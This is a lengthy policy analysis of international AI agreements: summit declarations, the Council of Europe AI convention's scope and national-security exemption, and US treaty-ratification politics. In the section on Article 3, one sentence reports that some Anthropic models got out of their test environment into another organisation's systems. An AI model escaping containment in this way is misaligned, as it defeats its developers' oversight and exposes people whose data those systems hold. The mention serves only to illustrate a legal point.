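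Governments published slightly different versions of this text. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies and says it remains open to new endorsements. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom appear only in the later Dutch list, which no longer includes the Japanese company Sakana AI. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) both include verification among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version omits it. These differences show how informally a government can join the declaration. They would cause trouble in a treaty, where a party's legal duties depend on the exact words.

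### Participation and specificity compared

| Text | Governments | US joined | China joined | Most specific element for governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 and the EU | Yes | Yes | A further meeting in 2024 |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 and the EU | Yes | No | An ambition to build a safety science network |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 and the EU | Yes | No | An ambition to propose severe-risk thresholds before the next summit |
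| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60, including organisations | No | Yes | Broad priorities |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 86 to 89, plus organisations | Yes | Yes | Voluntary initiatives |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 21 and the European Commission | No | No | A request for mandatory testing and a possible verifying body |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | 9 | No | No | Publication of evaluation findings in a standard format |

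The two texts that both the United States and China joined are among the vaguest, and neither country joined the two most demanding. This is roughly what the explanation predicts about content, but seven cases are few and other things changed at the same time. Hosts decided whom to invite, and the Paris Declaration had been open for only a day when the Dutch list appeared. A new American administration took office between Seoul and Paris. The Seoul Ministerial Statement doesn't fit the pattern, because the United States and most of the Bletchley group joined it even though it was fairly specific.

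The comparison gives less support to the claim that governments chose a non-binding form to attract more states. In Seoul, ten friendly countries and the EU met without China and still made no binding commitments. The signatories of the Call for Control wanted mandatory testing and perhaps an international body to verify compliance. They could have started negotiating a treaty among themselves, but they appealed to companies and the UN instead. They may have reasoned that a treaty without the United States and China would cover few frontier developers. If so, the obstacle is the absence of those two countries, and getting fifty others to sign a declaration does not remove it.

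Wide participation in these declarations may result mostly from their vague content rather than their non-binding form. The UN climate convention suggests this, since it is binding but vague and has near-universal membership. A treaty as undemanding as the New Delhi Declaration might have attracted most of the same countries, though probably not all of them, given the American position.

### What a refusal shows

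The Paris refusals are evidence that signing a non-binding text has political disadvantages, because no government would bother to refuse one that had none. Domestic critics and foreign governments can quote a signed declaration back at the signatory, and signing may strengthen an approach that it wants to resist. Refusing can also bring benefits regardless of what the text requires, as it did for a new American administration that wanted to signal a break with its predecessor's policy.

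Britain's behaviour shows that more demanding texts are not always harder for a government to sign. In September 2024 it signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, a treaty. Five months later the same government declined to sign the non-binding Paris statement, and in November 2026, under a different prime minister, Britain signed the more specific Paris Declaration. A government that cared only about keeping its freedom of action would have been most willing to sign the vague statement. The comparison with the convention is imperfect because signing it did not yet commit Britain to the treaty's main duties, but the two Paris texts have the same legal form.

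The United States has been selective as well. A week after the Paris Declaration it signed the San Francisco Declaration, alongside Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. That declaration concerns the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). Washington evidently signs AI declarations that protect its technological position or ask little of it, and stays out of those that point towards international oversight of its developers.

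### Institutions that grew out of the summits

Defenders of the summits value the institutions that followed more than the wording of the declarations. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) credit the Bletchley and Seoul meetings with national AI safety institutes, an international scientific report and the companies' safety commitments. In their view, regular summits also gave governments and companies deadlines and strengthened companies' safety teams. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) similarly judged the relationships formed around Bletchley to be arguably as important as the commitments. Velasco and colleagues have ties to the summit process. Co-author Yoshua Bengio chairs the scientific report, and organisers of earlier summits attended the workshop that informed the memo.

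The Bletchley declaration cannot have led to the British and American AI safety institutes. Sunak announced the British institute the week before the summit, and the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced a US institute on the opening day, according to Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023). The declaration came out that same day and did not mention institutes. The approaching summit probably influenced the timing of both announcements, since both governments wanted something to announce. The institutes that followed in Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada are better evidence that the summits spread the idea.

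The network is easier to trace to a text, because leaders announced their ambition to create it in the Seoul Statement of Intent, and officials launched it that November. It has survived political change, though with less emphasis on safety. The British body became the AI Security Institute in 2025 and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the signatories of the Paris Declaration want it to help make test results comparable across countries.

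Wide participation mattered most for the *International AI Safety Report*. Britain commissioned it at the Bletchley summit, and it appeared in an interim version before the Seoul summit and in full before the Paris one. Governments on both sides of the technological rivalry, including China's, nominated members of its advisory panel. A narrower group of allies could have produced a similar summary of the research, but the Chinese government would have had more reason to dismiss it.

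These are real achievements, and a treaty negotiation might have delayed some of them. But they are weak evidence that governments needed a non-binding agreement, because any government can set up a national institute without an international agreement. The institutes can test a model and report a dangerous capability, but the summit texts give them no power to stop its release or even to demand access to it.

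In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, an update to the memo, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) conclude that informal structures, agendas set by each host and an improvised secretariat limit the summits' long-term effect on policy. They renew a proposal to divide the series into two tracks. In the original version, countries with advanced AI capabilities would work on frontier governance with the leading companies, while a much larger group would discuss how AI can serve the public interest. A single text would then no longer have to combine wide participation with specific commitments.

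## The Council of Europe convention and its national-security exemption

Governments negotiated a treaty on AI at the Council of Europe, which they had not done at the summits. The organisation's 46 members, eleven other states and the EU took part in the talks. This makes the convention the best test of whether governments avoid binding themselves because they fear losing freedom of action. If that is the reason, they should have resisted most over military and intelligence uses of AI, and joined once the text exempted those uses.

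### Binding from the start

In May 2019, days before the OECD adopted its AI Principles, the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers agreed to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. It gave the task to an ad hoc committee that September. According to Hoxtell, who interviewed people involved in the talks, the committee surveyed existing soft law and ethical guidelines and concluded in December 2020 that a binding instrument would usefully complement them.

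The Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, had called for a binding instrument two months earlier. It reasoned that principles adopted voluntarily by companies do not necessarily lead to democratic oversight, according to *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a report for its legal affairs committee (Ævarsdóttir, 2024). More than 200 participants joined a consultation in 2021, and the idea of a binding text had broad support. A minority, largely from business and technical groups, worried that rigid rules would slow innovation or fall behind the technology.

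The Council of Europe's practice of making treaties probably mattered as much as these arguments. The AI convention is number 225 in its treaty series, and earlier treaties cover human rights, cybercrime and data protection. Of the OECD's 38 members, 27 also belong to the Council of Europe. Many of the same governments therefore worked on an OECD Recommendation and a Council of Europe treaty within a few years, and each time they used the organisation's usual form.

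The ad hoc committee also had to decide what kind of treaty to propose. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists three reasons the committee's feasibility study gave for preferring a framework convention to a more detailed one: detailed duties might be premature, states would be more willing to bind themselves, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation. People usually give these reasons for preferring soft law, but here they led to a looser treaty.

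A new committee began meeting in April 2022 and in June received its mandate to negotiate the convention. It finished the text in March 2024, after ten plenary meetings, and ministers adopted it on 17 May.

### Trading depth for breadth

The European Commission and the United States dominated the talks, according to Hoxtell, although neither the EU nor the United States could vote because they are not members of the Council of Europe. The Commission was then steering the AI Act through the EU's legislature and wanted a treaty that would not conflict with the act. It deliberately slowed the talks until the EU's governments gave it a negotiating mandate in November 2022, so serious bargaining began only in spring 2023.

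The Biden administration wanted democracies to agree on how governments should and should not use AI, partly to help it compete with China. But Congress had passed no general AI statute, and the administration could not easily promise other countries that it would regulate American companies. Its negotiators therefore favoured high-level principles and said from the beginning that they could accept binding rules only for public uses of AI, including companies' work for public agencies. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported them.

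The Commission wanted the treaty to cover private companies by default and let each state opt out, while the United States wanted companies excluded unless a state opted in. The American model largely prevailed, but the Commission secured a requirement that every party declare how it will deal with the private sector.

The EU gave up little by making the concession, because its companies would have to comply with the AI Act whatever the treaty required. Several EU governments, including those of Germany, France and Spain, also cared more about wide membership than a demanding text. Companies seem to have expected little from the treaty. Meta, Microsoft and IBM had been among the companies taking part, but Hoxtell found that business attendance at plenary meetings fell considerably after the committee released a consolidated draft in July 2023.

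Campaigners objected that the negotiators were weakening the treaty for everyone to suit one country. Ævarsdóttir quotes a letter to the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, which argued that the United States could claim an exception from any provision that conflicted with its law, instead of asking everyone else to give up safeguards. That would have preserved more of the treaty's safeguards, but the United States would have had to exempt its companies openly from a human-rights treaty. Hoxtell thinks the agreed wording appealed to the Americans because it spared them the embarrassment of doing so. The final text allows only one kind of reservation, for federal states, so most of its flexibility is available to every party.

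Like the clause on companies, much of the treaty is worded broadly. Most articles require a party to "adopt or maintain" measures, so existing law may be enough. The Council of Europe (2024) stressed in the treaty's explanatory report that no provision was intended to create new human rights obligations. Each party must consider whether to ban or suspend certain uses of AI, but decides for itself which uses are incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, complained in March 2024 that the draft prohibited nothing outright and that its general wording would lead countries to apply it differently.

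Outsiders can do little to check who argued for what. Governments negotiated the text in a closed drafting group, and Stoyanova found that the public records of the plenary meetings do not show individual states' positions. Ævarsdóttir, who attended several plenaries, recalls that the group settled the final compromises on the treaty's scope too late for the plenary to debate them meaningfully. Hoxtell's account is plausible but relies heavily on interviews with people who had positions to defend.

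### Article 3, clause by clause

Article 3 sets the convention's scope. Under paragraph 1(a), each party must apply the convention to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf. The drafters understood "public authority" to include supranational, regional and municipal bodies, as well as private persons exercising official powers. A city that hires a contractor to run its AI system remains responsible for meeting the convention's requirements.

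Paragraph 1(b) covers all other private activity. A party must "address risks and impacts" from it, and must declare on signing or ratifying whether it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures". It can change this declaration at any time. A party cannot choose to do nothing, so it is slightly misleading to call this an opt-in, as Hoxtell does. But according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, appropriate measures need not include legislation and may be administrative or voluntary.

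Under paragraph 2, a party "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities related to protecting its national security interests, whether a public agency or a company carries them out. The exemption comes with the understanding that these activities will be consistent with international law, including human rights law, and will respect the party's democratic institutions. The exemption is optional, so a government could still apply the convention to its intelligence services.

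Paragraph 3 exempts research and development from the convention if the AI system is not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Campaigners had wanted firm duties from the design stage onwards, including compulsory impact assessments for high-risk systems. Government officials resisted these duties because they feared stifling innovation.

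Under paragraph 4, matters relating to national defence "do not fall within the scope" of the convention, and parties have no option to include them. The drafters took this wording from the Statute of the Council of Europe, the organisation's 1949 founding treaty.

### Reporting and follow-up

Each party must appoint at least one independent domestic body to oversee compliance and give it adequate powers and resources. The party must also report to a Conference of the Parties, within two years of joining and periodically after that, on what it has done about public authorities and private companies. It does not have to report on its armed forces or on activities it has excluded on national-security grounds.

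The conference, made up of representatives of the parties, can recommend how to interpret the treaty, discuss amendments, hold public hearings and help to settle disputes amicably, but it cannot rule that a party has broken the treaty. Parties in a dispute must settle it by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, and no court has automatic authority over them. An amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so a single government could stop the others from narrowing an exemption.

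Much depends on the conference's rules of procedure, which the parties must adopt by consensus within a year of the convention's entry into force. These rules will set the format of national reports and the process for handling them. Ævarsdóttir's committee hoped that reporting and peer pressure would gradually lead more governments to apply the full obligations to companies. That is possible, but the parties will judge one another's efforts, and those that chose the lighter option will have little reason to demand a strict review.

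The European Court of Human Rights may give the AI convention more force. The court often consults other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights, and Stoyanova argues that the AI convention's principles can guide the development of human rights standards. The court's use of the convention would affect European governments but not the United States, Canada or Japan, which are outside its jurisdiction.

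### One model in five settings

If the convention is in force and a company in a state that is party to it is developing a frontier model, the state's duties depend on who is using the model and for what purpose.

| Setting | Part of Article 3 | The state's duty under the convention | Regular report to other parties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company is still training the model | Paragraph 3 | None for the training itself, unless testing could interfere with rights | No |
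| A welfare office uses it | Paragraph 1(a) | Apply all the principles, remedies and risk-management duties | Yes |
| An intelligence service uses it for national security | Paragraph 2 | None, unless the state chooses to apply the convention | No |
| An army uses it | Paragraph 4 | None | No |
| The company sells it to consumers | Paragraph 1(b) | Address the risks, through the convention's principles or other measures | Yes |

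Training a model on the company's own computers would normally be exempt. Testing is less clearly exempt, because a model that gets out of its test environment into another organisation's systems, as some of Anthropic's did, could interfere with the privacy of people whose data those systems hold. A government could reasonably conclude that such tests fall within the convention. The text is also unclear on whether a model that only the company's own staff can use has been made "available for use". The drafters expected that once a company releases a model, the model's design and development should in principle comply as well. Parties should also exchange relevant information about significant risks that arise in research.

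The convention protects people most when a welfare office uses AI. An official might, for example, follow a model's recommendation to refuse an application for housing benefit. Under Article 14, the state must have measures to ensure that the office documents the system and that the applicant can get enough information to contest a decision the system made or "substantially informed". The applicant must also be able to complain to a competent authority. Article 16 requires measures for assessing and monitoring risks, which could reveal that the model wrongly rejects disabled applicants more often than others. If applicants talk to the model directly, the state must try to ensure they know it is not a person.

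These duties come with many qualifications. States must require testing before first use only "where appropriate", and they must provide remedies only to the extent that their other international obligations require. A welfare office that already follows good administrative law might have little to change.

Even for an intelligence service, whether the exemption applies depends more on the purpose of the activity than on who uses the system. Under the explanatory report, dual-use systems remain within the convention insofar as the state intends them for purposes other than national security. The convention also covers ordinary policing unless national security is at stake, so it applies to police who use an AI system to investigate burglaries but might not apply to an investigation of a suspected terrorist. The state makes that judgement itself, and the treaty gives no international body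 the power to overrule it.

The convention does not cover the army's use, even if the state would prefer to include it. Other international law, including human rights law and the law of armed conflict, still applies to what the army does with the model.

For consumers, the answer varies by country. The Dutch Treaty Database contains declarations on private companies from Norway, Ukraine and the EU:

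- Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors. A Norwegian consumer should therefore benefit from much the same rules on transparency, accountability and remedies as the welfare applicant.
- Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures" but has not specified them. A consumer in Kyiv cannot tell from the declaration what protection to expect.
- The EU will rely on the AI Act, so a consumer in Paris would use that Act and other EU laws instead of the treaty itself.

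The United States has not made such a declaration and need not do so until it ratifies. Because voluntary measures can count, it could plausibly cite company pledges such as the accord of September 2026. It would then be relying on developers' voluntary promises to meet a binding legal duty.

### Who wanted the national-security exemption

Hoxtell reports that American officials argued for covering national-security uses, whereas EU governments would not give the Commission a mandate to include them. The sovereignty-cost explanation would instead suggest that the United States demanded the exemption, because it has very large intelligence services.

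The Americans had two reasons for wanting the treaty to cover security agencies. They expected it to be open to any government, and thought that duties on these agencies would keep out states that violate human rights, such as China. They also wanted a norm that states which respect human rights should not use national security as an excuse for exceptions. The final text weakens the first reason. Under Article 31, a state that did not take part in the negotiations can join only by invitation, and every existing party must consent. The parties could therefore have kept China out without covering their own intelligence services, though this does not affect the second reason, which does not depend on who can join.

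The European position came from a dispute within the EU. The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act excluded military uses but did not expressly exempt national security. Member states insisted on a wider exemption, citing the EU treaty's rule that national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. They won, and the final Act excludes military, defence and national-security purposes. This also settled the Commission's position in the Council of Europe negotiations, and the United States eventually accepted that the Europeans would not change it.

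EU governments may therefore have been protecting themselves from EU institutions as much as from foreign governments. A treaty negotiated by the Commission on intelligence work could have given the EU some authority over a field its members had reserved for themselves. This is still a concern about sovereignty, but it arises from the EU's unusual division of powers and is not specific to AI. Governments outside the EU also supported the exemption, but Hoxtell does not name them or give their reasons.

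### Critics and defenders of the exemption

In March 2024, civil-society groups and academics urged negotiators to reject "blanket exemptions" for national security and defence. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions argued that AI used for surveillance, data collection and decisions about supposed threats could endanger freedom of movement, assembly and expression, and that exempting it would leave a gap in protection. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) also calls the clause a blanket exemption, but misquotes it as covering "national interests" instead of "national security interests". The actual wording is narrower, since a government could describe almost any economic policy as in the national interest.

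The exemption can still fairly be called "blanket" in one respect, because an activity only has to be "related to" national security to qualify. The state does not have to show that applying the convention would harm its security, or that exempting the activity is necessary.

Ævarsdóttir's committee proposed a stricter clause in April 2024, under which a party could restrict the convention's application only if the AI activities were "necessary to protect its national security or national defence interests". The committee also wanted to delete the separate exclusion for defence, which would have brought armed forces within the convention, subject to the same necessity test. Ministers adopted the treaty a month later without either change.

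The clause's defenders point out that governments using the exemption are still bound by law. The Council of Europe's explanatory report emphasises that human rights treaties already cover national security. Security activities that interfere with human rights must have a basis in law and, under the applicable treaties, must be necessary and proportionate. Civil-society groups helped secure the clause's reference to international law. Its defenders can also argue that governments would have refused a treaty without the exemption, leaving everyone, including welfare applicants, without a convention.

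Existing human rights law still applies to the national-security activities that the convention exempts, and it has been enforced against intelligence services before. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that parts of Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy. But the exemption removes the documentation and notice duties that would help people enforce such rights. If an intelligence service uses an AI model to put someone on a watch list, that person may never learn that AI was involved and would have little chance of proving a violation.

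The political argument is harder to assess. The EU's position gave negotiators good reason to believe that a treaty covering national security was impossible, but this does not show that they needed wording as broad as "related to". A necessity test would have let each government make the first judgement about its own security, while requiring it to give reasons.

### Security clauses in other treaties

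Governments have accepted much tighter security clauses in other treaties, and in some cases have let outsiders review how they use them.

| Treaty | How it treats security | Who can review a state's use of the clause |
|---|---|---|
| AI convention | A state need not apply the treaty to activities related to national security | Nobody under the treaty |
| European Convention on Human Rights (right to privacy) | Interference must be lawful and necessary in a democratic society | The European Court of Human Rights |
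| 2018 amendments to the Council of Europe's data-protection convention | Exceptions must be set out in law, necessary and proportionate | National supervisory bodies and courts |
| General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade | A state may take action it considers necessary for its essential security in certain circumstances, such as war | A trade panel, to a limited extent |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | The ban applies to armed forces | International inspectors |

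The human-rights institutions' network drew a similar contrast when it objected to the draft. Under the European Convention on Human Rights and its UN counterpart, national security can justify restricting certain rights, but the restriction remains subject to the treaty. The AI convention instead allows the whole activity to be removed from its scope. The trade agreement gives governments more latitude than the human-rights treaties do, but a World Trade Organization panel ruled in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, that it could check whether the required circumstances existed.

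The Chemical Weapons Convention goes furthest in limiting its parties' freedom. They gave up a type of weapon and agreed to admit inspectors to military sites, in return for assurance that their rivals would do the same. The AI convention offers governments no comparable return for opening their intelligence work to review. A state gains little security from knowing, for example, that Norway's intelligence service documents its use of AI. This may be why governments refused even a modest limit on their sovereignty.

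### How much sovereignty cost explains

The convention's defence exclusion is weak evidence about AI governance, since it repeats a limit in the Council of Europe's 1949 Statute. The drafters had some choice, because the European Court of Human Rights has applied the European Convention on Human Rights to armed forces, for example in a 2011 judgment over civilian deaths involving British troops in Iraq. But repeating the Statute's limit was an easy solution, which is enough to explain the exclusion without any concern specific to AI.

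The national-security clause is better evidence because governments argued over it and a group of them would not accept a treaty without it. That matches the prediction that resistance would be strongest over security. The American position, however, counts against the simplest version of the explanation. The United States was willing to accept duties on its security agencies but firmly resisted duties on its companies. Above all, it guarded its freedom to decide whether and how to regulate the private sector. Hoxtell attributes this largely to the limits on what a president can promise without Congress, so domestic law may explain it better than a general attachment to sovereignty.

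Governments have also kept security out of many non-binding texts. The Bletchley Declaration does not mention military uses, and the General Assembly's resolution of March 2024 covers only the non-military domain. If governments were concerned only about losing legal freedom, they could have addressed military uses in texts that impose no legal duty. Their reluctance to discuss security therefore does more to explain which subjects AI agreements cover than whether those agreements are binding.

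For military AI, governments have tended to use separate forums. In a 2023 resolution that Ævarsdóttir summarises, the Parliamentary Assembly considered the parties to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons the appropriate group to regulate autonomous weapons. The Assembly wanted a treaty, but it proposed a non-binding code of conduct as the realistic first step until the parties could agree on binding rules.

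The convention shows that governments can agree on a binding AI text when it exempts their most sensitive activities. A treaty on frontier AI could not use the same exemptions without losing much of its purpose. Limits on training would fail if the treaty exempted research, and limits on dangerous capabilities would fail if a government could have a model with those capabilities built for its intelligence service. Governments would have to give up far more sovereignty under such a treaty than under the convention, so their acceptance of the convention is only weak evidence that they would accept the treaty.

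### Signatures, ratifications and the EU's member states

The EU's ratification still appeared to be the only one in early December 2026, and online claims that the convention is already in force are wrong. The twenty states that the Dutch Treaty Database listed as signatories in October consist of fifteen members of the Council of Europe and five others:

- **Council of Europe members:** Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom
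- **Other states:** Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

If the EU's signature is counted for its 27 members, 42 of the Council of Europe's 46 members have supported the treaty. Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not. The treaty gave up depth to attract more countries, but support is weaker outside the organisation. Of the eleven other states that joined the negotiations, six have not signed: Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru.

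Their absence is some evidence against the view that states avoid binding treaties to protect their sovereignty, because the exemptions were available to them too. The slow pace of ratification is stronger evidence. A government that has signed knows it can leave out its intelligence services, and the treaty does not cover its army at all, so fear of losing freedom over security cannot easily explain why none of the twenty states has ratified.

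According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), only the EU, and not its member states, should become a party to the convention. The convention overlaps so heavily with the AI Act that, in the Commission's view, joining it could affect common EU rules, which gives the EU exclusive power to conclude it. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. Agreements that the EU concludes bind its member states under EU law, so France and Germany will have duties under the convention without having signed it. They will carry out these duties through the AI Act and other EU legislation.

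This arrangement does not extend to national security. The Commission proposed that its representatives take no position on it at the Conference of the Parties, because national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. In principle, a party can choose to apply the convention to its intelligence services, but the EU does not control any national intelligence service, so it cannot make that choice for France or Germany.

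The Commission also plans to ask for 27 votes at the conference, one for each member state. If the other parties refuse, it will propose that member states join alongside the EU. The conference will settle its voting rules only after the convention enters into force, so this fallback cannot help bring that about.

Ratification by the EU alone has also made the remaining threshold harder to reach. As long as the EU acts for its 27 members, the three ratifications still needed from Council of Europe member states must come from the other 19, fifteen of which have signed. The convention will enter into force on the first day of the month following a three-month wait after the fifth ratification overall. Even if four signatories, including at least three of those 19 states, all ratified in December 2026, it would not enter into force until 1 April 2027.

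## Avoiding ratification by national legislatures

Governments may prefer declarations to treaties because a parliament can delay a treaty for years or reject it, while a president or prime minister can usually join a declaration without anyone else's approval. Legislatures might also be why none of the twenty states that have signed the Council of Europe's AI convention has ratified it.

The suspicion that governments choose nonbinding agreements to avoid ratification is strongest about the United States. In 2015 a congressional committee asked John Kerry, then secretary of state, why the Obama administration had not made its nuclear deal with Iran a treaty. He answered that "you can't pass a treaty anymore" (quoted in Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, 2023). Guzman and Meyer object that few other governments face such a difficult legislature,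 but their objection is somewhat weaker if those governments want the United States to take part.

### How an American president makes commitments abroad

| Route | Who must approve | What it can cover | How a later president can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty under Article II of the Constitution | Two-thirds of the senators present and voting | Almost any subject | By giving notice under the treaty's terms |
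| Congressional-executive agreement | Majorities in both houses of Congress, before or after the negotiations | Whatever Congress authorises or approves | By giving notice, though any statute that carries it out stays until Congress repeals it |
| Sole executive agreement | The president alone | Matters within the president's own powers, such as recognising governments and settling claims | By giving notice under the agreement's terms |
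| Non-binding instrument | The president or an agency | Practically any subject | At once, without breaking international law |

All of these except the non-binding instrument are treaties under international law, although American lawyers use "treaty" only for agreements that go to the Senate.

The Senate route is usually the slowest. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) sets out the steps. The president sends the treaty to the Senate, which refers it to the Foreign Relations Committee. The committee can report it to the full Senate or decline to act, in which case the treaty stays with the committee from one Congress to the next. One labour convention has been waiting since President Truman submitted it in 1949. If the committee reports a treaty but the Senate does not finish considering it before that Congress ends, the committee has to report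 it again. Senators can amend the text and attach reservations by simple majority, but the final resolution needs a two-thirds vote, so 34 senators can always defeat it. If the Senate approves the treaty, the president still decides whether to ratify it.

A congressional-executive agreement avoids the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs, but Congress must still approve it or have authorised it in advance, and opponents in the Senate can usually force supporters to find 60 votes. A sole executive agreement rests on the president's constitutional powers alone, and the courts have never defined its limits in detail. The State Department has cited those powers alone for a security agreement with Ukraine, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). A president probably could not restrict AI developers this way, because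 the restriction would need a basis in domestic law, and the Supreme Court has described the president's power to make such law by executive agreement as narrow.

Making an American commitment binding gives it only limited protection from withdrawal. In 2002 President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from a missile defence treaty without a Senate vote, and the AI convention lets any party leave about three months after giving notice. Non-binding deals are even easier to abandon, as President Trump abandoned the Iran deal in 2018. A commitment is most durable when Congress has also written it into a statute. Bradley and colleagues add that open debate and a vote in the legislature show other governments how much domestic support an agreement has. A foreign government worried about the next American election therefore has a reason to want ratification, even if the president would rather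 avoid the political fight.

### The duty to report non-binding instruments

Non-binding texts also used to appeal to the executive because Congress might never hear of them. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the State Department to report only binding agreements that had not gone to the Senate. Congress amended the act in December 2022, and since September 2023 the department has had to send Congress a monthly list of significant non-binding instruments, with their texts and legal basis, and to publish most of them within 120 days of their taking effect.

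An instrument qualifies if it "could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact" on American foreign policy. It also qualifies if the chair or the senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee asks for it in writing, as a senator did in April 2025 over an arrangement to detain deportees in El Salvador. The law exempts instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. This exemption does not cover every military text, since the State Department has reported a multilateral understanding on the responsible military use of AI.

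*International Commitments* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the State Department reported 311 agreements and instruments between October 2023 and March 2025, nearly a third of them late. Hollis (2026), in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice*, counts 88 of the 311 as non-binding.

The duty gives Congress information but no vote, and the Cato Institute (2026) notes that "transparency is not the same as consent". The duty probably has little effect on whether governments choose a treaty or a declaration on AI, because they publish summit declarations anyway.

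### Three thousand American agreements

Bradley and colleagues collected more than 3,000 American non-binding agreements to find out how common they are, some through freedom-of-information requests to 23 agencies. About 800 were joint statements from meetings, and the rest were more formal documents. The formal ones often look like treaties, and 45% of them use the word "shall", which the State Department advises negotiators to avoid in a non-binding text.

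The collection is incomplete, but the number of formal agreements in it rises over time while binding agreements decline. President Clinton sent the Senate about 23 treaties a year and President Obama about five. Kerry's complaint might explain that drop, but not why binding executive agreements, which need no two-thirds vote, also fell from an average of 257 a year under Clinton to 148 under Obama. Presidents and agencies seem to have moved away from binding agreements even when the Senate was not an obstacle.

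Officials gave other reasons in interviews. One at the Environmental Protection Agency preferred non-binding agreements in case the agency lost its funding. An antitrust official described them as "trust-building exercises" with newer partners such as China, India and Russia. An official at the nuclear regulator said that agencies in Canada, Australia and India cannot sign binding agreements themselves, and that sending one to a higher level can take years.

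That last reason probably applies to technical cooperation on AI. In April 2024 Britain and the United States signed a memorandum of understanding for their AI safety institutes to test models together, and arranging this by treaty would have been cumbersome. Summit declarations are different. Bradley and colleagues point out that officials issue joint statements during or just after a meeting, when there is no time for ratification, and that the promises are usually too general to need it. Avoiding the Senate may be a motive for such declarations, but they would probably have been non-binding anyway.

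### The AI convention and Congress

No president appears to have sent the AI convention to the Senate. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaties* page did not list it in August 2026, when the newest entry was a treaty with the United Arab Emirates from January 2025. President Biden left office four and a half months after signing the convention. His administration took about fifteen months to send the Senate an agreement on marine life in the high seas, so the delay over the AI convention does not show that the administration expected the Senate to reject it.

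The Trump administration seems to have made no public statement about the American signature and, judging by the Dutch Treaty Database, had not withdrawn it by late October 2026. In February 2025 it refused to join the Paris summit statement, which did not need Senate approval, so its reluctance must have some cause besides the need for ratification.

The explanation fits the Biden administration better. Hoxtell notes that without a federal AI statute, the administration could use only existing tools such as executive orders. A treaty with strict duties for companies would have needed the Senate's consent and then, probably, a new statute passed by both houses. But the administration's negotiators joined the talks knowing that the convention would be binding, and they pressed for general principles instead of strict duties. A difficult legislature led to a vaguer treaty, whereas the explanation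 predicts that the United States would have pressed for a declaration.

A president can join a treaty more easily if he or she already has the domestic powers needed to carry it out. Obama brought the United States into the Paris climate agreement without a new vote in Congress and relied on existing statutes to pursue the country's emissions target. The EU was in a similar position with the AI convention because it had already passed the AI Act. No federal statute gives an American president comparable powers over frontier AI.

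In December 2026, Congress was still debating a law to regulate advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer, described three major proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a developer released an advanced model. With such a law, a president could promise other governments to keep enforcing rules that American companies already had to follow.

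A two-thirds Senate majority normally requires votes from both parties, and there is little sign of such a majority on AI. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators might not even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November elections. Two weeks earlier, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) described three other proposals, including a ban on superintelligence, none of which had a vote in prospect.

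### Governments with easier legislatures

If ratification were the general obstacle, governments that can get a treaty approved easily should be readier to make binding commitments.

| Government | What approval requires | AI convention |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The government lays the treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days; no vote is necessary | Signed September 2024, not ratified |
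| Canada | The government tables the treaty in the House of Commons; no vote is necessary | Signed February 2025, not ratified |
| Japan | A majority in the Diet, where the lower house can prevail over the upper | Signed February 2025, not ratified |
| European Union | A majority in the European Parliament, then a decision by member governments | Signed September 2024, ratified May 2026 |
| China | A decision by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which the Communist Party controls | Not signed |
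| United States | Two-thirds of senators present and voting | Signed September 2024, not ratified |

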